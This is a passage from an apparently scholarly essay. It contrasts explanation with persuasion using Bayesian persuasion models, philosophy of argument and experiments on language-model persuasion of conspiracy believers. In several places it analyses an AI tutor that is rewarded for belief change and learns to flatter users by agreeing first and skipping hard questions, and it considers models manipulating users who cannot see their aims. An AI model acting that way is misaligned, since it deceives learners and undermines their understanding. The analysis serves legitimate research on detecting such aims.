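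The prosecutor gains only because he wants convictions. Evidence that clears an innocent defendant doesn't hurt him, since the judge was going to acquit anyway, while evidence that raises the judge's confidence in guilt to 0.5 wins a conviction. If he wanted to maximize her confidence instead, every possible investigation would give him the same average, 0.3. That confidence is P(c | m), the belief-change formula. A speaker therefore can't improve the belief-change objective, averaged over the cases where the claim is true and those where it is false, when the listener is Bayesian and knows how the speaker chooses messages.

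Pupils' belief in what they are taught can rise on average without breaking this rule, if what they are taught is true. *Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2022) shows that someone who knows a claim is true should expect a Bayesian listener's belief in it to rise on average, unless the evidence has no bearing on the claim. For a guilty defendant, the persuasive investigation raises the judge's probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, and full disclosure raises it to 1. For an innocent defendant, the persuasive investigation lowers it to about 0.21 on average. These changes average to zero only across all defendants together. A companion paper, also called *Posterior Probabilities* (2022), adds that every further observation raises the average belief in the truth again. A teacher who presents honest evidence can therefore expect to move pupils toward whatever is true, but a speaker with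 a fixed target can expect such evidence to raise belief in it only if it is true.

As an exception, honest evidence can be expected to make people slightly less sure of a true claim. Hart and Rinott illustrate this with numbers that would fit a murder mystery. The suspects are an outsider, the cook and the butler, all equally likely, so the claim that someone in the household (the cook or the butler) did it starts at 67 percent. A knife is more likely to be missing from the kitchen if the cook did it (a chance of 3/4) than if the butler did (1/2) or the outsider did (3/8). A missing knife raises the household claim to 77 percent, and a full set of knives lowers it to 55 percent. If the butler did it, the two findings are equally likely, so someone who knows he is guilty should expect people's confidence in the household claim to fall to slightly under 66 percent on average, even though the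 claim is true.

The prosecutor example also assumes that he can't hide an unwelcome result. In defense of this assumption, Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruling that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favoring the accused, and the requirement that researchers register medical trials in advance. They also prove that a speaker who can't commit to reporting every result never does better than one who can. Their results are therefore an upper limit on what persuasion can achieve, but only against a rational listener who knows how the speaker selects evidence. Most people who use a chat assistant don't know what its developer rewarded, so a persuading system could shift their beliefs much further than the prosecutor shifts the judge's.

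### Teaching by choosing examples

The prosecutor chooses evidence to win convictions, and a teacher can choose evidence in much the same way for a different purpose. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher who knows the correct hypothesis *h* and picks an example *d* to show the learner. In their model,

chance of picking d is proportional to P(h | d)ᵅ

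Here P(h | d) is the probability that the learner would assign to the correct hypothesis after seeing the example. The exponent α (alpha) sets how strongly the teacher favors examples that make this probability high. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the hypothesis, and as α grows, the teacher comes to pick only the example that gives the highest probability. The researchers set α to 1, so the teacher picks an example that would bring the learner to 0.8 four times as often as one that would bring the learner to 0.2.

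The learner in this model knows that the teacher is trying to help and takes that into account. The researchers tested the idea with a game in which the teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks a few points as inside or outside it, and the learner uses those points to guess where the rectangle is. Suppose the teacher can mark two points inside it. If the learner expects them to be at opposite corners, the learner will draw the tightest rectangle around them. A teacher who foresees this will choose opposite corners, as the learner expected.

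People played much as the model predicts. Eighteen students acted as teachers, and 87 percent of the points they chose inside the rectangle were in the corners, after adjusting for area. Of the points they marked outside the rectangle, 97 percent were close to its edge, where they rule out the most alternatives. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not. The two groups differed in more than their beliefs about the teacher, since one had chosen its own points, but both results fit the view that learners draw stronger conclusions from examples they think someone chose to help them.

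The teacher's formula is the belief-change formula, with the true hypothesis as the target claim. Nothing in the mathematics requires the target to be true. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, make this explicit by writing both aims the same way. They use w for the actual state of the world and w* for the state that the speaker wants the listener to believe in:

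value of informing = ln P(w | m)

value of persuading = ln P(w* | m)

The symbol ln is the natural logarithm, and P is now the belief of a listener who takes the message at face value. For a speaker who cares about both informing and persuading, the total is the first value plus β (beta) times the second. When β is 0, the speaker only informs, and as β grows, the speaker cares more about persuading. On this account, teaching is belief change in which the truth sets the target, and replacing one symbol turns the formula for informing into the formula for persuading.

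A speaker could therefore use the same method to deceive. To make the learner believe that a large rectangle is small, the speaker could mark two points close together near its middle. Both points are inside the rectangle, but a learner who assumed the speaker was teaching would draw a small rectangle tightly around them. This works better the more the learner relies on the speaker to be helpful.

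Shafto and colleagues' model doesn't separate belief from comprehension, because in the rectangle game believing a hypothesis includes being able to apply it. Each hypothesis is a complete rule, so a learner who believes in the right rectangle can say whether any new point is inside it. But a learner can give the sentence "The tilt causes the seasons" a probability of 0.90 and still have no rule for answering a transfer question. A developer who rewarded an AI model for raising belief in true sentences would have copied the formula for teaching without the complete rules that made it work in the game.

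### When weak evidence backfires

Learners in the rectangle game do better by assuming that the speaker wants to help, but listeners can also protect themselves by assuming the opposite. Psychologists call it the *weak evidence effect* when a weak argument for a claim makes people believe it less. For instance, if a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may conclude that the defendant is probably innocent. According to Barnett and colleagues, the juror expects the prosecutor to present the best evidence there is, and so infers that there is nothing stronger.

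They tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge can't. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the average length is above five inches, and the other if the judge decides it is below. Each may reveal one stick. Suppose the first contestant reveals a six-inch stick. Taken at face value, this is slight evidence that the average is above five. But if the contestant has shown the longest stick, then the other four are at most six inches each, and the average will exceed five only if nearly all of them are close to that.

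The 723 participants first predicted which stick each contestant would show from an example set, then played the judge and saw one stick. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick first. When these participants saw a weak stick, their average rating was 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favored the contestant's side. The rest gave an average rating of 50.1 after seeing the same weak stick. So the weak evidence backfired only among people who expected the strongest evidence first. However, the researchers did not assign these expectations, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they made. Telling some participants at random that contestants always show their strongest stick would be a more convincing test.

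P(c | m) therefore depends on both the message and what the listener thinks the speaker is trying to do. Message A, the report that astronomers agree, might give a value of 0.90 when it comes from a teacher. If the speaker has an obvious stake in the answer, a learner might wonder why there was no explanation, and the value could be much lower. A skilled persuader therefore has a reason to look like a teacher. Barnett and colleagues mention the related possibility that speakers avoid their strongest arguments to appear neutral.

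### Opposite lessons from the same evidence

Listeners can also react differently to a message because their background beliefs differ. Freeborn (2024) models this in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, building on *Belief polarization is not always irrational* by Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014). His example is a barometer that reads "low pressure". A working barometer reads "low" 90 percent of the time when the pressure is low and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. For a systematically misleading barometer, the percentages are reversed.

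Suppose two people both start with a probability of 0.5 that the pressure is low. The first is 80 percent sure that the barometer works. For her, the chance of a "low" reading is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the pressure is low, and 0.26 if it isn't, so the reading raises her probability to 0.74. The second is only 20 percent sure that it works. For him the two chances are swapped, so the same reading lowers his probability to 0.26. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. When Freeborn simulated 40 people who kept receiving shared evidence about the reading, they split into two groups, with views about the pressure correlated with views about the barometer.

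The second person has to think the barometer tends to give the wrong reading, which is a strong kind of distrust. If he thought a bad barometer gave random readings, the "low" reading would move him up to 0.58, in the same direction as the first person but less far. So someone who merely thinks astronomers are guessing would learn little from message A, and only someone who thinks they are usually wrong or lying should take their agreement as evidence against the tilt.

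Neither person breaks the rule that beliefs can't shift on average, because neither knew in advance what the barometer would read. A "high" reading would have sent them the other way. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst uses this point to object to explanations of this kind. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, he argues, it is irrational for people to polarize in a way they could have predicted, however much their background beliefs or their trust in sources differ. According to *Polarization is not standard Bayesian*, people's beliefs often do change predictably as they sort themselves by ideology. Dorst concludes that the standard assumptions are wrong and that the people may still be rational. If he is right, the Bayesian listener in all of these models only roughly approximates a real one. Within the standard theory, Danenberg (2025) shows in *Bayesian Polarization* that public evidence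 can push rational people toward opposite extremes on every issue at once, but that some stronger forms of divergence can't occur.

In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) see a similar pattern in American opinion about the 2018 Senate testimony of Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh. Before the hearing, 42 percent of people were unsure whom to believe. Days later, 22 percent were unsure, 73 percent of Democrats believed Ford, and 74 percent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. People had watched the same testimony and drawn opposite conclusions, though the polls can't show whether anyone reasoned well.

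The researchers suspected that persuasion works better when the speaker first finds some shared assumptions. They used a language model to label the tactics in replies from 3,051 discussions on an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. Conceding a point was the strongest predictor of success, and showing empathy also predicted it. Using logic and evidence weakly predicted failure. People may simply respond better to polite replies, and the labels are rough, so the results only weakly support the theory. Still, they suggest that a model rewarded for belief change would learn to begin by agreeing with people.

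Freeborn's barometer is a problem for the accuracy objective as well. If the pressure is low, the same honest reading raises one person's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.74 and lowers the other's to 0.26. To make both people accurate, an explainer would first have to find out what each thought of the barometer and address that. Comprehension is easier to achieve, because both people can say what the pressure is if the barometer works.

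## The argument that explanation and persuasion differ in aim and not in words

In the formulas for informing and persuading, only one symbol changes, the one for what the speaker wants the listener to believe. Philosophers of language and argument have reached a similar view without any mathematics. On this view, explaining and persuading are two things a speaker can do with the same sentence, and the speaker's purpose settles which one is going on. The argument has three premises:

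1. A speaker can produce the same text either to explain or to persuade.
2. If two acts share a text, the text can't be what makes them different kinds of act.
3. What differs between them is what the speaker is trying to bring about in the listener.

Therefore, explanation and persuasion differ in aim and not in words.

### One sentence, two uses

The example of two systems sending the same paragraph about the Earth's tilt was invented, but ordinary sentences can also be used both to persuade and to explain. *Understanding, Arguments, And Explanations* (2006) gives the example "We can know that God exists because we can see the order in Creation". This is an argument when said to a non-believer, but a teacher in a seminary could use the same words to explain the part that nature plays in a revealed religion. The word "because" doesn't distinguish the two uses, since it can introduce either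 a reason for believing something or its cause.

A well-known counterexample to the philosopher Carl Hempel's account of explanation weakens one objection to premise 2, that explanations have a logical form of their own, which a careful reader could find in the text. Hempel thought that an explanation is an argument showing that an event was to be expected, given certain facts and laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes the counterexample: the barometer is falling rapidly, and whenever it does so a storm is approaching, so a storm is approaching. This argument has Hempel's form and gives a good reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm.

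The barometer example also shows that words matter more than the argument implies, because they limit which aims a text can serve. A falling barometer can't explain a storm, whatever the writer intends, because it doesn't cause the storm. Similarly, a message saying only that astronomers agree about the tilt can persuade people, but no one could use it to work out the season in South Africa. The argument applies to texts like the tilt paragraph, which are good enough to both explain and persuade.

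An alternative to premise 3 is that the difference lies in the listener's doubts. Bex and Walton (2011), in *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue*, describe a test from logic textbooks. Under this test, the statement that the space shuttle Challenger exploded because a seal called an O-ring failed is an explanation, because nobody doubts that the shuttle exploded. If the explosion were in doubt, the statement would be an argument. But Walton (2004) concedes in *A new dialectical theory of explanation* that this test leaves many cases undecided. The tilt paragraph is one of them. It counts as an explanation of why summer comes in June, since the learner in Canada doesn't doubt that it does. But the learner does doubt that the tilt is the cause, so the paragraph also counts as an argument for that claim. To choose between the two readings, we have to ask what the speaker's aim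 was.

It matters whether a speaker is arguing or explaining, because circular reasoning is a fault in an argument but can be harmless in an explanation. In an example from Bex and Walton, Allen argues that his city's old warehouses are architecturally valuable because older buildings give the town its character. Beth agrees, but asks why older buildings do that, and Allen answers that older buildings are architecturally valuable. If he were trying to prove both claims, he would be arguing in a circle. But Beth has already accepted that the buildings give the town its character, so he is only helping her to see why. Some good explanations have to be circular because they describe a circular process. Bex and Walton mention a diabetic whose weight gain raises his insulin, which makes him eat more and gain more weight.

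### Achinstein, Austin and Walton

The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives the argument its most direct support. In *The Nature of Explanation*, he starts from the act of explaining and treats an explanation as the product of that act. According to Gaszczyk's *Helping others to understand*, Achinstein thinks that to explain something is to communicate with the intention of making it understandable. John Turri's rival account instead requires the speaker to understand what they are explaining.

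Gaszczyk tests both accounts on Stella, a university teacher who is an expert on the theory of evolution and also a creationist. She thinks the theory is false, but explains it accurately because she considers that her duty, and her students come to understand evolution. Something is wrong with her explanation on Turri's account, while on Achinstein's she has done what an explainer should do. Like Dellsén's string theorist, Stella works with a theory she doesn't believe, so if she is explaining, then explaining can't consist in passing on one's own beliefs. Gaszczyk does think she is insincere, since her students will naturally assume she believes what she tells them.

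But Achinstein's account doesn't separate explanation from belief as clearly as the argument requires. For him, making something understandable means giving the listener the relevant knowledge, and knowledge normally includes belief. His explainer is therefore closer to Plato's teacher than to a system optimized for comprehension.

People seem to judge speakers by their aims. Gaszczyk reports an experiment, run with Krogulska, in which participants read about someone giving a false explanation. In some versions the speaker was simplifying to help the audience learn, and in others the speaker wanted to deceive. The explanations were identical, but participants were significantly more likely to say that the deceivers had lied. This supports premise 3 only indirectly, because lying and persuading are different.

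Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, distinguishes three things a person does with an utterance. The person says something with a certain meaning, does something *in* saying it, such as warning, informing or arguing, and brings something about *by* saying it, such as convincing or alarming somebody. So "he said that", "he argued that" and "he convinced me that" can all describe one remark. If someone says "It is going to charge", everyone may know what the words mean and still not know whether they were a warning. This example fits the first two premises well.

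In Austin's distinction, explaining is something a speaker does in saying something, while persuading is an effect of saying it, so the same words can do both. We can say "I argue that" but not "I convince you that", because convincing depends on the listener. A tutor can explain the seasons *in* sending the tilt paragraph and convince the learner *by* sending it. Austin also stresses that speakers can fail to produce the effects they intend and can produce others by accident. For example, you might put someone off a plan by innocently telling them its consequences. Whether a text persuaded anyone is therefore separate from whether the speaker was trying to persuade, and the argument concerns only what the speaker was trying to do. When people who explained a headline came to believe it more, this may have been an unintended effect of the same kind.

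Walton, in *Informal Logic*, classifies dialogues by their goals. A persuasion dialogue begins with a conflict of opinions, and one party defends a claim that the other disputes. An information-seeking dialogue begins when someone needs information, and a negotiation begins with a conflict of interests. In an inquiry, the parties work together to increase what they know. Walton also distinguishes the goal of a dialogue from the goals of the people in it. In a persuasion dialogue, each person wants to win the other over, but the purpose of the exchange is to resolve or clarify the issue.

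Bex and Walton set out rules for a formal dialogue that separate arguing from explaining. A player may argue only for a claim that the other player has not accepted, and may explain only a claim that both accept. After hearing an argument, the other player can concede the claim, but after hearing an explanation, they must say whether they understood it. The rules therefore judge an argument by whether it wins acceptance and an explanation by whether it is understood. Real teaching does not always fit these rules, because a pupil may need an explanation of an account they reject.

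### Over many messages, the aim shows

One objection is that explanation and persuasion do differ in their words over a long enough conversation. Two systems that produce the same paragraph will seldom produce the same replies to everything that follows. Suppose the learner writes back, "But isn't the Earth nearer the Sun at some times of year?" A system that aims to teach has every reason to answer yes, in January, and to ask what that means for the idea that distance causes the seasons. A system that aims to persuade would admit it only if this raised agreement more than changing the subject would. After twenty exchanges, an observer could probably tell the systems apart by what each had selected, omitted and said in answer to follow-up questions.

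One can reply that these patterns are only evidence of an aim, and that different aims can produce similar patterns. Teachers also leave out a lot. Gaszczyk describes a primary-school teacher who tells pupils that humans descended from apes, instead of the more exact point that humans and great apes share an ancestor. The teacher does this to avoid confusing the pupils, not to keep them from doubting, as a persuader would. To tell these aims apart, we would need to know what the speaker would say to someone ready for the detail.

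The reply succeeds, but it changes the conclusion. If two speakers would say the same things in every situation, including ones that never arise, no difference in their aims could matter to a listener. It is more accurate to say that explanation and persuasion differ in how the speaker chooses texts, even though both can produce the same text.

### The listener has only the words

A learner can learn the same things from a sound paragraph about the tilt no matter who sent it. Why should the learner care about an aim nobody can see?

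The difference in aim may not matter much for that one paragraph, but listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If a teacher mentions no serious objection to the tilt account, the learner can reasonably assume there isn't one, which isn't a safe assumption when the speaker is trying to persuade. The learners in the rectangle game relied on a teacher's choices in much the same way.

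A listener who doesn't know the aim can still take precautions. Walton recommends judging an ambiguous text conditionally, by one set of standards if it is an argument and another if it is an explanation. The listener could ask what an opponent would say about the text and whether it helps to answer a new question. Bex and Walton suggest questioning the other party when it is unclear whether they are arguing or explaining, but a chat assistant can only respond with more text shaped by the same training.

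### Where a model's aim is

Achinstein's definition requires an intention, and a language model may not have any. In *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, Yuan, Allott and Kissine describe models as producing fluent language without communicative intentions, even though people seem to hold conversations with them. If they are right, no model has ever explained anything in Achinstein's sense. Gaszczyk discusses the similar case of a teacher who reads a textbook aloud without understanding any of it. The pupils may learn from this, but arguably the teacher isn't explaining.

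The argument can survive this objection if "aim" covers more than conscious intention. Klenk (2024) points out in *Rethinking Manipulation* that influence can have a purpose that nobody in particular intended. If a website makes a subscription hard to cancel, the function of that design is to keep subscribers, and this explains why the design exists. Similarly, the function of a system that recommends videos may be to keep people watching. In this sense, a language model's aim is whatever result explains why it produces its messages.

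One can look for that result in the reward used in training, the instructions the model receives, or the behavior it has learned, and these can conflict. Suppose a developer trains a tutor by rewarding it whenever users answer yes to "Did this explanation convince you?" A school then instructs the tutor to make sure that pupils can work out the consequences of what they read. But the tutor has learned that users say yes more often if it begins by agreeing with them and stops before the hard questions. It was rewarded for changing beliefs and instructed to produce understanding, but its behavior is closer to flattery, which neither the developer nor the school asked for.

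Which of these is the aim depends on why we want to know. The reward shows what the developer chose to encourage, and the instructions show what the school wanted. The pupil has to deal with the learned behavior, so that is the best candidate for the system's aim. It is also the hardest to find, because a developer can read the reward and the instructions but can discover the learned aim only by varying the situation and checking which result the messages consistently promote. We can't infer it from the user's intentions either. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI increases the risk of "unwitting manipulation", where the person using the system means no harm.

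### The view that the means matter

Other philosophers look at how the influence works instead of what it is for. On this view, legitimate influence gives listeners reasons they can assess, while manipulation bypasses their judgment. Cass Sunstein calls an action manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This approach has a practical advantage for AI, since we can examine a message without knowing the system's aim. It also implies that the tilt paragraph is equally acceptable from either system.

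Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation can happen openly, and so rejects a popular version of the view, which says that it is always hidden. In his example, a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He openly manipulates her by telling her again and again that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk also considers a car salesman who tells a customer, "imagine what your colleagues would think". If manipulation had to stay hidden, the customer could undo it by noticing, but Klenk thinks the salesman is acting manipulatively whether or not the customer sees through it.

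An example Klenk takes from the philosopher Gorin is a harder case for anyone who looks only at the means. A politician gives voters rational arguments, but only because she expects rational arguments to win the election. Klenk thinks there is something manipulative about her even though her means are excellent, because she cares only about what works. The persuading system is like this politician when it sends the tilt paragraph.

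Klenk's own definition combines the two approaches. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows the person any reasons they have for doing so. The definition thus includes both an aim and a means, and connects them through the speaker's reason for choosing those means. Klenk first called this lack of concern "carelessness" but later changed the term to "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness, and manipulators often plan with great care.

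On this definition, the persuading system is manipulative even when its paragraph is faultless. It sends good reasons if they raise agreement most, and would send an empty appeal to experts if that worked better. The teaching system sends the paragraph because it shows how the tilt produces the seasons. Klenk's view therefore leads to the same conclusion about these two systems as the argument from aims. It also suggests that the means seemed to matter so much because people who want to show others their reasons mostly use methods that do so.

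The view has two weaknesses as an account of explanation. First, it distinguishes manipulation from honest persuasion, but not honest persuasion from explanation. An advocate who wants you to accept a claim, and cares that you do so for good reasons, isn't a manipulator in Klenk's sense, but she may still be disappointed if you understand her perfectly and disagree. Second, the definition may be too broad. Klenk accepts that it covers parents who get small children to do things without giving reasons, and says that such manipulation may often be permissible. But it might also cover one of his own examples of ordinary purposeful influence, shouting "Hold the door!", since a person who shouts that may care only about the door. Klenk also sees a risk of labeling too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

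### Four tests

Klenk suggests testing whether a speaker is indifferent to reasons by comparing the method they chose with the one they would have chosen to reveal reasons. Four other questions about what a speaker would do can help identify the aim. The table applies them to the two systems, a car salesman, a defense lawyer and a doctor who recommends an operation.

| | Content if the listener understood and disagreed? | Would mention a fact against the claim? | Would the method work equally well for the opposite claim? | Would disclose the aim? |
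|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching system | Yes | Yes, if it helped the learner understand | Not the tilt paragraph | Yes |
| Persuading system | No | Only if it raised agreement | An appeal to experts might; the tilt paragraph would not | Only if it did not reduce agreement |
| Salesman | No | Only if candor helped the sale | An appeal to pride would | Yes, in general terms |
| Defense lawyer | No | Rarely, unless the other side would raise it anyway | An appeal to sympathy might; a solid alibi would not | Yes |
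| Doctor | Not content, but would accept it | Yes, including the risks | Her authority might; the medical evidence would not | Yes |

Of the four, being content with disagreement is closest to the definition of a comprehension objective, and the doctor is the difficult case. She wants the patient to have the operation, as Gorgias did when he visited his brother's patients, but she also wants the patient to understand it. If the patient understands and refuses, she will accept the decision unhappily. A speaker can therefore have both aims, and the important difference is which one the speaker gives up when they conflict. A good doctor won't obtain consent by leaving the patient confused about the risks, while the salesman might be happy with a confused customer who buys the car.

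A speaker can easily pass the test of mentioning an unwelcome fact for the wrong reason. A salesman who admits that a car uses a lot of fuel may sell more cars, because customers then trust him about everything else. Concessions were also associated with success in the online discussions that Freeborn and colleagues studied. The test is therefore informative only if disclosing the fact would make the speaker less likely to succeed, as when the salesman mentions an engine fault that the customer would never find.

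Asking whether the method would also work for the opposite claim tests the means more than the aim. The salesman's line about colleagues would sell any impressive car, whereas the trunk measurements favor only the car with the larger trunk. The persuading system passes the test when it sends the tilt paragraph, which can't support the distance theory, but it would use another method if its target claim changed. The teaching system could fail the test without departing from its aim, since a learner can also understand a clear account of the false distance theory. The test matters more for an accuracy objective, where the truth of the claim counts.

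Disclosing an intent to persuade doesn't turn persuasion into explanation. Klenk cites Gorin's proposed norm that people should not hide intentions that bear on the other person's interests. The salesman and the lawyer can both satisfy this norm because everyone knows what they want, so listeners can discount what they say. *Understanding, Arguments, And Explanations* gives a lawyer arguing for a client as an example of argument serving a social purpose. In Walton's terms, the lawyer's goal is to win, while the trial's goal is to settle the case correctly. The court gives the other side a lawyer too, who can supply what the first lawyer leaves out. Someone alone with a persuasive chat assistant has no one to do this, even if the assistant announces its aim.

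With people, these tests are mostly hypothetical, but a developer can run them on a model by repeating a conversation with one change. In one version, the learner answers every transfer question correctly and then writes, "I see why the tilt would cause the seasons, but I don't believe that it does." A model that aimed only at comprehension would have achieved its aim, so if it kept arguing, it would also be aiming at belief, whatever its reward and instructions were. The developer could then give the model a false target claim and see whether it argued just as hard for that.

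## What happens when a model is told to inform and not to persuade

Changing only a model's instructions is one way to test the argument that explanation and persuasion differ in aim and not in words. If a model told to persuade and one told to inform choose the same facts, people should end up with similar beliefs after talking with either. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried this in *Just the Facts* with Americans who believed in conspiracy theories.

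### Conspiracy theories and the facts against them

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and gave their reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4 condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds of chat with GPT-4 about the theory and rated the sentence again. The first ratings of the 1,290 people in the main analysis averaged 81.8.

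The researchers randomly assigned participants to eight versions of the experiment. In the standard version, which closely follows a study the team published in 2024, they instructed the model to persuade the user to stop believing the theory. In the informing version, they instructed it to provide accurate information about the state of the evidence. In another, they told it to persuade without using evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. The table leaves out two versions that changed only how the researchers measured belief and produced results similar to those of the standard version.

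| Version | Average fall in belief (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade (standard) | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Inform | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Persuade, in replies as short as possible | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| Persuade, presented to the participant as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Persuade, after telling the participant so | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Persuade without evidence | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

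Telling the model to inform reduced belief about as much as telling it to persuade. But the informing group had only 127 people, and the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost four points in favor of persuading to five in favor of informing. Still, informing very likely achieved at least half of the standard effect.

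Taking away the evidence made a much bigger difference. The abstract of an earlier version, *Just the facts*, called the result without evidence a null effect, but the full analysis shows a small fall of 3.8 points. Part of that is probably drift, since people in a second experiment who chatted about unrelated topics, such as cats and dogs, also fell by 1.4 points. Without evidence, GPT-4 still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91 percent of its first messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. These conversations contained 0.7 specific empirical claims on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. One such claim was that the flag on the Moon had a rod along its top edge to hold it out. As Costello and colleagues acknowledge, the instruction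 removed facts, sources and precision together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

The informing model wrote differently from the persuading one, mainly by doing less to build rapport. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, rate the first message of each conversation for various persuasive strategies. The two models scored about the same on facts and evidence, but the informing model scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on building rapport. That difference seems to have mattered little, because messages with more evidence were followed by larger falls in belief, while messages with more rapport were not. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't assign amounts of rapport at random.

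Asking the model for short replies halved the number of words and cut the *information density* (the number of checkable factual claims in a message or conversation) from about 26 claims per conversation to 18, with no detectable loss of effect on belief. In the second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, against 14.6 for a full conversation. Answering objections one by one gives a persuader more chances to select and omit information, but a single message produced most of the effect.

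The informing model's instructions still steered the conversation toward a verdict on the theory, so this result does not show that the aim makes no difference. The researchers named the theory and asked the model to explain which of the claims behind it held up, which did not, and whether the theory as a whole was believable. If the theory is false, a model that follows these instructions will choose facts against it, as a persuader would. In the terms used earlier, the informing model had an accuracy objective with only one question, and the persuader's target claim (that the theory is false) was true. The formulas therefore predict roughly what the experiment found.

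The two aims should produce different results when a conspiracy theory is true. For example, President Nixon's aides conspired to cover up the Watergate burglary. If a participant named that theory, the standard instructions would have the model argue against it, while a model told to inform should leave the participant more confident in it. An experiment with equal numbers of true and false theories would be a much harder test of whether the aim matters. It could also test comprehension, which Costello and colleagues did not measure. Their participants rated how much they believed a sentence, so nobody knows whether they could have explained the evidence that changed their minds.

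### When ordinary explanation counts as persuasion

If facts are what persuade people, a model that answers an ordinary question with facts may be persuading them without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* tries to measure how often this happens. The researchers took 40 posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, mental health, politics and simple explanations, and turned each into a question. They simulated 6,000 conversations in which language models wrote both sides. The simulated users responded in 15 styles, such as asking for facts, venting or arguing, and five models played the assistant. In some conversations the assistant only had to write the next reply, and in others it was told to be persuasive.

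Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled up to three persuasive techniques in each of the assistant's replies, from a list of 40. When the assistant had no instructions to persuade, 7,654 of its 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. The most common was "Logical Appeal", in 68.9 percent of replies, followed by "Framing", which presents something in a particular light, in 34.3 percent. Only 63.4 percent of 372 popular human comments on the same posts contained at least one technique.

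These figures mean less than they seem to, because the coding scheme counts ordinary explanation as persuasion. The researchers gave the labeling model three worked examples. One explains that nicotine patches help people quit smoking by delivering a lower dose of nicotine, which gradually weans the body off it and weakens cravings. The example is labeled Logical Appeal because the speaker explains step by step why their point is correct. By that standard, the paragraph about the Earth's tilt is also a Logical Appeal, whether it comes from the persuading system or the teaching system. Another example classifies statistics about deaths from smoking as "Evidence-based Persuasion".

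The results fit this reading. Logical Appeal was most common, at 82 percent, in conversations based on the forum where people ask for simple explanations. A measure that counts almost every reply as persuasive can't distinguish explaining from persuading. The labels are also rough. In a check against two human experts, 58.3 percent of the labeling model's labels matched a label given by at least one expert. The researchers caution that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message is persuasive. Their simulated users also had no beliefs to change.

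Comparing the two sets of instructions is more informative because the same coding scheme applies to both. When the researchers told the models to convince the user that their answer was correct, Logical Appeal rose to 77.4 percent and Framing rose by 18.4 percentage points. Reflective Thinking fell from about 21 percent of replies to 3.7 percent. This category covers questions that prompt users to examine their own situation or reasons, such as asking a smoker what makes them think about quitting now.

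One would expect this kind of difference over many messages. Both models give reasons, but a question that might lead the user somewhere else does little to help a model instructed to convince. Some of the drop may be an artifact, because the labeling model could name only three techniques per reply, and others may have crowded this one out as they became more common. Asking people to reflect also doesn't test whether they have understood. A better audit for this purpose would count how often the model asks a transfer question and how often it mentions a fact that makes its own answer less convincing.

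### Detail, confidence and belief

While the audit covered what models write, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) examined how such writing affects readers. In the study, 304 Americans rated claims from 0 to 100 percent, read an AI response and rated the claims again. Some claims were factual, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and others were matters of opinion. The researchers varied how much detail the response gave (citations, facts and statistics) and how confident it sounded (from words like "might" to words like "clearly").

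Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone went with the largest changes in belief overall. Highly confident ones also moved people's ratings but were less likely to make them switch sides. An explainer has to choose an amount of detail and a tone, so these results suggest that there is no neutral way to present an answer. A tutor who adds a statistic to make something clearer, and hedges because the evidence is uncertain, is also writing in the style that changed beliefs most. (For the opinion claims, the AI response always argued for or against the statement, so only the factual half of the experiment resembles a model asked to inform.)

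Wu and colleagues also found a surprising number of people who moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. Someone who looked only at the ratings would mistake this confusion for disagreement. Measuring belief change alone can therefore make a persuasive text look weak when it was only unclear.

### How far views move in open discussion

Questions about Olympic venues have right answers, but people also talk with AI systems about policies on which reasonable people differ. For these, researchers need another standard for judging whether a change of mind is an improvement. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing AI conversations with *deliberative polls*. In a deliberative poll, organizers ask a representative sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss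 the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. The result is meant to show what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly.

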